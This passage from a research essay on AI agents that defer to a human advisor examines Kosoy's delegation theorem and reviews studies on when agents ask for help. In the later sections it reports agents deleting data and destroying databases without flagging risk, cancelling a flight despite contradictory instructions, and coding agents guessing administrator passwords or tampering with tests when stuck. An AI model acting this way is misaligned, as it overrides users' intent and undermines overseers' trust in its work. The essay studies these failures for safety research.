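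The robot runs Kosoy's algorithm with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the reagent is always harmless and the advisor adds it half the time. Under the second, the reagent explodes in hot weather, so the advisor never adds it then. Neither hypothesis involves humidity.

The first weeks are dry. On cool days both hypotheses permit adding the reagent, so the robot adds it without asking. On hot days only the first hypothesis permits it, so the robot delegates whenever it would have added the reagent. After two delegations on average, the advisor adds it, which eliminates the second hypothesis. The robot is now certain that the reagent is harmless, so it never asks again and destroys the laboratory on the first humid day.

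The advisor acted safely throughout. Nothing the robot saw before the explosion contradicted the surviving hypothesis, so checking how well that hypothesis fitted the data would not have revealed a problem.

The laboratory would have survived if the robot had also considered a third hypothesis, that the reagent explodes in humid air. The robot would have delegated on humid days, and each time the advisor waited, the odds in favour of "always harmless" would have halved. After ten such answers, the probability of "always harmless" would have been below 0.1%. If the robot discarded hypotheses below that threshold, it would then have waited on humid days without asking the advisor.

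But the designer has to think of humidity, or choose a class broad enough to include it. Suppose the robot records 1,000 conditions each day, and the reagent may explode when some unknown pair of them occurs together. That gives 499,500 hypotheses. If each condition holds independently on half of all days, each addition by the advisor rules out about a quarter of the remaining pairs, and about 46 additions rule out nearly all of them. If each condition holds on only one day in a hundred, an addition rules out about 50 pairs on average, so the robot needs to see at least 10,000 additions to rule out every pair. The broader class protects the robot from surprises, but it also makes the robot ask about a great many rare combinations.

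A hypothesis class that contains the truth can stop containing it if the truth changes. In an experiment in *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), a learner that chose its samples according to its own uncertainty learned faster for 500 steps than one that sampled at random. When the quantity they were estimating then shifted, the first learner's error jumped above the second's and stayed there for a while, because it had to unlearn beliefs it had become confident in. That learner kept sampling, but an agent that stops asking once it is certain may never see evidence of the change.

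Set-valued models could leave the effect of humidity open instead of getting it wrong, but the existing bounds for them don't cover delegation.

### An advisor who is almost never optimal

Kosoy requires the advisor to act optimally with probability above ε in every state. This is a modest requirement when the only actions are pressing one of three buttons, but in a realistic task a single action may be a paragraph, a plan or an hour's work. Suppose an action consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, and the advisor gets each one right half the time, independently. The chance of getting all 50 right is 2⁻⁵⁰, so ε must be below that, and 1/ε must be above about 1.1×10¹⁵. At one delegation per second, the agent would wait about 36 million years on average to see one optimal action.

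The number of possible actions, |A|, is also 2⁵⁰. The horizon in Kosoy's corollary grows in proportion to 1/ε + |A|. With two hypotheses and the other values from the earlier table, it rises from 67 million steps to about 10²².

The agent could delegate each of the 50 choices separately. Then ε is just under a half and there are only two actions. Even if recoverable errors now last 50 times as many steps, the required horizon is about 800 million choices, or 16 million complete sequences. But, as Kosoy has pointed out, the advisor has to be ready to take over at any moment, which is unrealistic if the agent makes decisions quickly. Grouping choices into longer intervals gives the advisor more time but brings back the exponential penalty. With separate delegation, the advisor also has to finish sequences that the agent began, and do so safely.

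Kosoy proposes to fix this by lowering the benchmark. The advisor would need only some minimum chance of taking a "good enough" action, and the agent would be measured against the best policy made up of such actions. The advisor in the example meets a standard of 30 well-made choices out of 50 about one time in ten, but meets a standard of 40 only about once in 84,000 attempts.

This was a passing suggestion rather than a theorem, and I would not expect it to work for every class.

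Each particular sequence still has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. If every sequence could be fatal for a different reason, the agent would learn nothing about the others from seeing the advisor complete one, and it could only repeat sequences it had already seen. The repair is more promising when the danger depends on a few of the choices. For example, if a "yes" on the seventeenth choice is fatal under a rival hypothesis, half of the advisor's sequences contradict that hypothesis.

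A rich class also makes the meaning of ε less clear. A detailed enough model of a person might predict each choice with certainty. The advisor would then take an optimal action with probability 1 in some states and 0 in others, and a single 0 violates the theorem's assumption. Kosoy has suggested that the advisor's choices need to be random only under a coarse model, while the agent uses a finer model alongside it. How to make this precise remains an open question.

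### An advisor who doesn't understand the situation

The advisor must also act safely in every state the agent can reach, including states that no person would create. In a discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, Jessica Taylor asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. To know which actions are catastrophic, the advisor might have to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world.

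Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem and traced part of it to hidden reasoning. Even if an agent behaved exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor couldn't see the reasoning behind its actions, and so couldn't carry on with the plan after taking over halfway. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a written "diary" of their reasoning, as far as possible. An agent that imitates the advisor's safe behaviour would then keep the diary too.

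Taylor thought that this captured only part of the difficulty, because the agent also changes the world around the advisor. For example, the agent might be building a nuclear reactor when the advisor doesn't know how reactors work. The agent could write the plan in the diary first, but Taylor saw this as just another name for transparency. Kosoy replied that designers wouldn't need a separate technique to add transparency, because an advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, and so the agent wouldn't either.

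The reply works only if the agent gives explanations the advisor might have written. That restriction makes it harder for the agent to mislead the advisor. But an advisor who knows no reactor physics has almost no chance of writing a correct design, so ε becomes tiny again. Without the restriction, the theorem doesn't rule out explanations that are persuasive but false. Kosoy also had to assume that writing in the diary has no side effects, and called for a formal analysis that treats the advisor as a learning agent too.

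A more modest requirement is that the advisor avoid whatever looks like a trap given their own beliefs. Kosoy considers this more realistic than requiring the advisor to know the traps in the physical world. The agent would then do nearly as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs, though not necessarily in reality. Kosoy's 2017 result for uncertain advisors had this form, but the 2019 theorem can't simply be restated this way, because it covers finite MDPs and a belief spread over several finite MDPs is generally not itself a finite MDP.

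An agent might instead learn how far to trust its advisor. *Learning to Trust* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a running estimate of its advisor's reliability. When the suggestions were random, the agent soon detected this and cut its requests to an average of 0.33 per trial. This is useful where the agent can recover from bad advice, but near a trap, a single bad suggestion may cause irreversible harm before the agent learns to distrust its advisor.

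### Softer requirements

Kosoy has proposed two ways to relax the requirement that the advisor never make an unsafe move. One allows a small chance of losing long-term value, or of corrupting the advisor or the reward signal, while the advisor is in control. Kosoy's reason is that an AI might have to stop other, dangerous AI systems, which the advisor can't do alone.

These small risks add up over many delegations. The finite bound allows 6.1 million delegations for ten hypotheses, so keeping the total risk to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 610 million per delegation. Replacing N with a smaller measure would help with safety as well as speed, because fewer delegations give a fallible advisor fewer chances to fail.

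Kosoy also proposes keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to the advisor's, as measured by the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the strictest version, the agent can make any outcome at most k times as likely as the advisor would. If the advisor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe over a whole run and k = 10, the agent has at most a 1% chance. Kosoy expects this approach to handle gradual harms too, such as a slow drift in values in which no single step is a trap.

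The example with 50 choices shows how staying close to the advisor limits the agent. For a single sequence, k = 10 lets the agent choose from the best tenth of the sequences the advisor might produce, which have about 30 or more well-made choices, compared with the advisor's average of 25. Guaranteeing a perfect sequence would require k = 2⁵⁰. If the same k = 10 has to cover a run of 1,000 sequences, an even split allows a factor of only 1.0023 for each, which is enough to avoid only the worst 0.23% of the advisor's sequences.

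The designer could allow a factor of 2 on each step instead, but these factors multiply over the run, as they do for Cohen and colleagues' imitator. This does little harm if the advisor's risk is tiny in every state, because the agent's risk on each step is then at most twice the advisor's. But the advisor must again be reliable in situations the agent has created, which Taylor doubted. Kosoy described the approach as a plan and did not give a proof.

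### What approximations keep and lose

Kosoy calls an algorithm "weakly feasible" if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and "strongly feasible" if its running time is polynomial even when the class is far too large to list. Posterior sampling over a short list is weakly feasible. But weak feasibility still allows on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations when hypotheses take 1,000 bits to describe. When Kosoy drew the distinction, guarantees for strongly feasible algorithms existed only in narrow settings, such as reinforcement learning with few states.

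A practical agent might replace its full set of hypotheses with a sample from its posterior, and ask the advisor whenever any sampled hypothesis forbids the intended action. A hypothesis with 1% posterior probability will be missing from about 37% of samples of size 100, and from 0.7% of samples of size 500. For a hypothesis at a discard threshold of 0.1%, the agent needs a sample of about 4,600 to bring the chance of a miss down to 1%. Sampling preserves most of the protection against dangers the agent considers fairly likely, but loses much of the protection against unlikely ones, which were the reason for setting a low threshold.

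For neural networks, even drawing a fair sample is usually too hard. *When to ASK* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout, a common substitute that runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats variation in the outputs as uncertainty. When this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the agent consults a language model. The paper sets the threshold from uncertainty observed during training, so it doesn't correspond to any bound on risk. The variants also come from a single training run, so they may all be confidently wrong about something that never appeared in it.

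The agent in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) estimates its own chance of success from signs of uncertainty in its output, rather than tracking hypotheses about the world. It hands over to a stronger model when that has the higher expected value. This method takes little compute and has a regret bound, but the bound depends on calibration, meaning that the agent should succeed on about 90% of the tasks where it estimates a 90% chance. In simulations, the method failed when calibration was poor, as expected from the theory.

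### Do trained agents ask at the right moment?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several such signals in CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the trained agent tended to jump over it and run on to the far wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the advisor and could supply single actions on request. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

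Five versions of the agent asked for help when their action probabilities indicated uncertainty, for example when even the most likely action had a low probability. All five did better than an agent without help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But they asked mostly at the far wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when they came across the coin. Two other versions used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector trained on observations from the training levels, and did somewhat better. An agent that asked at random moments clearly beat the five versions based on action probabilities and roughly matched the two with the detector.

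The researchers showed that better timing was possible by training two further policies on the test levels themselves, solely to measure the room for improvement. The policy that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the original agent's internal features, and it asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). The researchers concluded that these features don't represent the coin, which makes the agent similar to the laboratory robot that had no hypothesis about humidity. The similarity check that Plaut and colleagues rely on would fail here too, because a distance computed from such features wouldn't reflect a misplaced coin.

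*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger comparison, which covered 23 methods, 19 environments and more than 2,600 policies. The environments included grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. The agents trained without the expert and were tested on unfamiliar tasks. Their score was the reward minus a penalty for getting help, averaged over a range of penalty sizes. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned frequency beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19 environments, policies trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the existing methods, so those methods were missing useful opportunities to ask.

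Asking for help at random does well in these tests because the tasks reset. Early help can put a character back on course, and missing a coin affects only one level. In an environment with a trap, an agent that asks on a random 10% of its steps would take the fatal step without asking 90% of the time.

Results with language models are somewhat more encouraging. In *ReDAct* (2026), Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues let a small model defer individual decisions to a larger one when it assigned low probability to the wording of its own proposed action. On 400 simulated household tasks, the small model succeeded 68.3% of the time alone, 77.0% when it deferred at random and 80.8% when it deferred when uncertain. The large model alone succeeded 78.3% of the time. The small model deferred only about 15% of its decisions.

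The gap between random and uncertainty-based help is modest, given standard errors of one to three percentage points. Another model labeled 2,411 steps as sound or mistaken, and the best uncertainty signal was higher for a mistaken step than for a sound one 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Requests for help also clustered late in the household tasks. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to failing runs, in which the small model became more uncertain as it went further off course. Help at that stage can rescue a task, but it comes too late to keep the agent out of a trap.

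Agents with access to real tools have a related problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to hold back emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. The tests date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

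An agent may not warn of the danger either. An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) identified 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

Still, the option of asking can prevent harm even when agents use it imperfectly. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents given tasks they could not complete legitimately. Some tried to guess administrator passwords or tamper with the tests, always after seeing enough evidence that they were stuck. In 4,271 pairs of runs, giving agents a tool for handing the task to a human cut the share of runs with unsafe requests from 3.89% to 0.68%.

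Training can also improve the timing of questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks with complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the gaps and ask about them. They then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on either kind of task helped with the other. The training signal relied on people to mark every gap in advance, which they can't do for dangers nobody has thought of.
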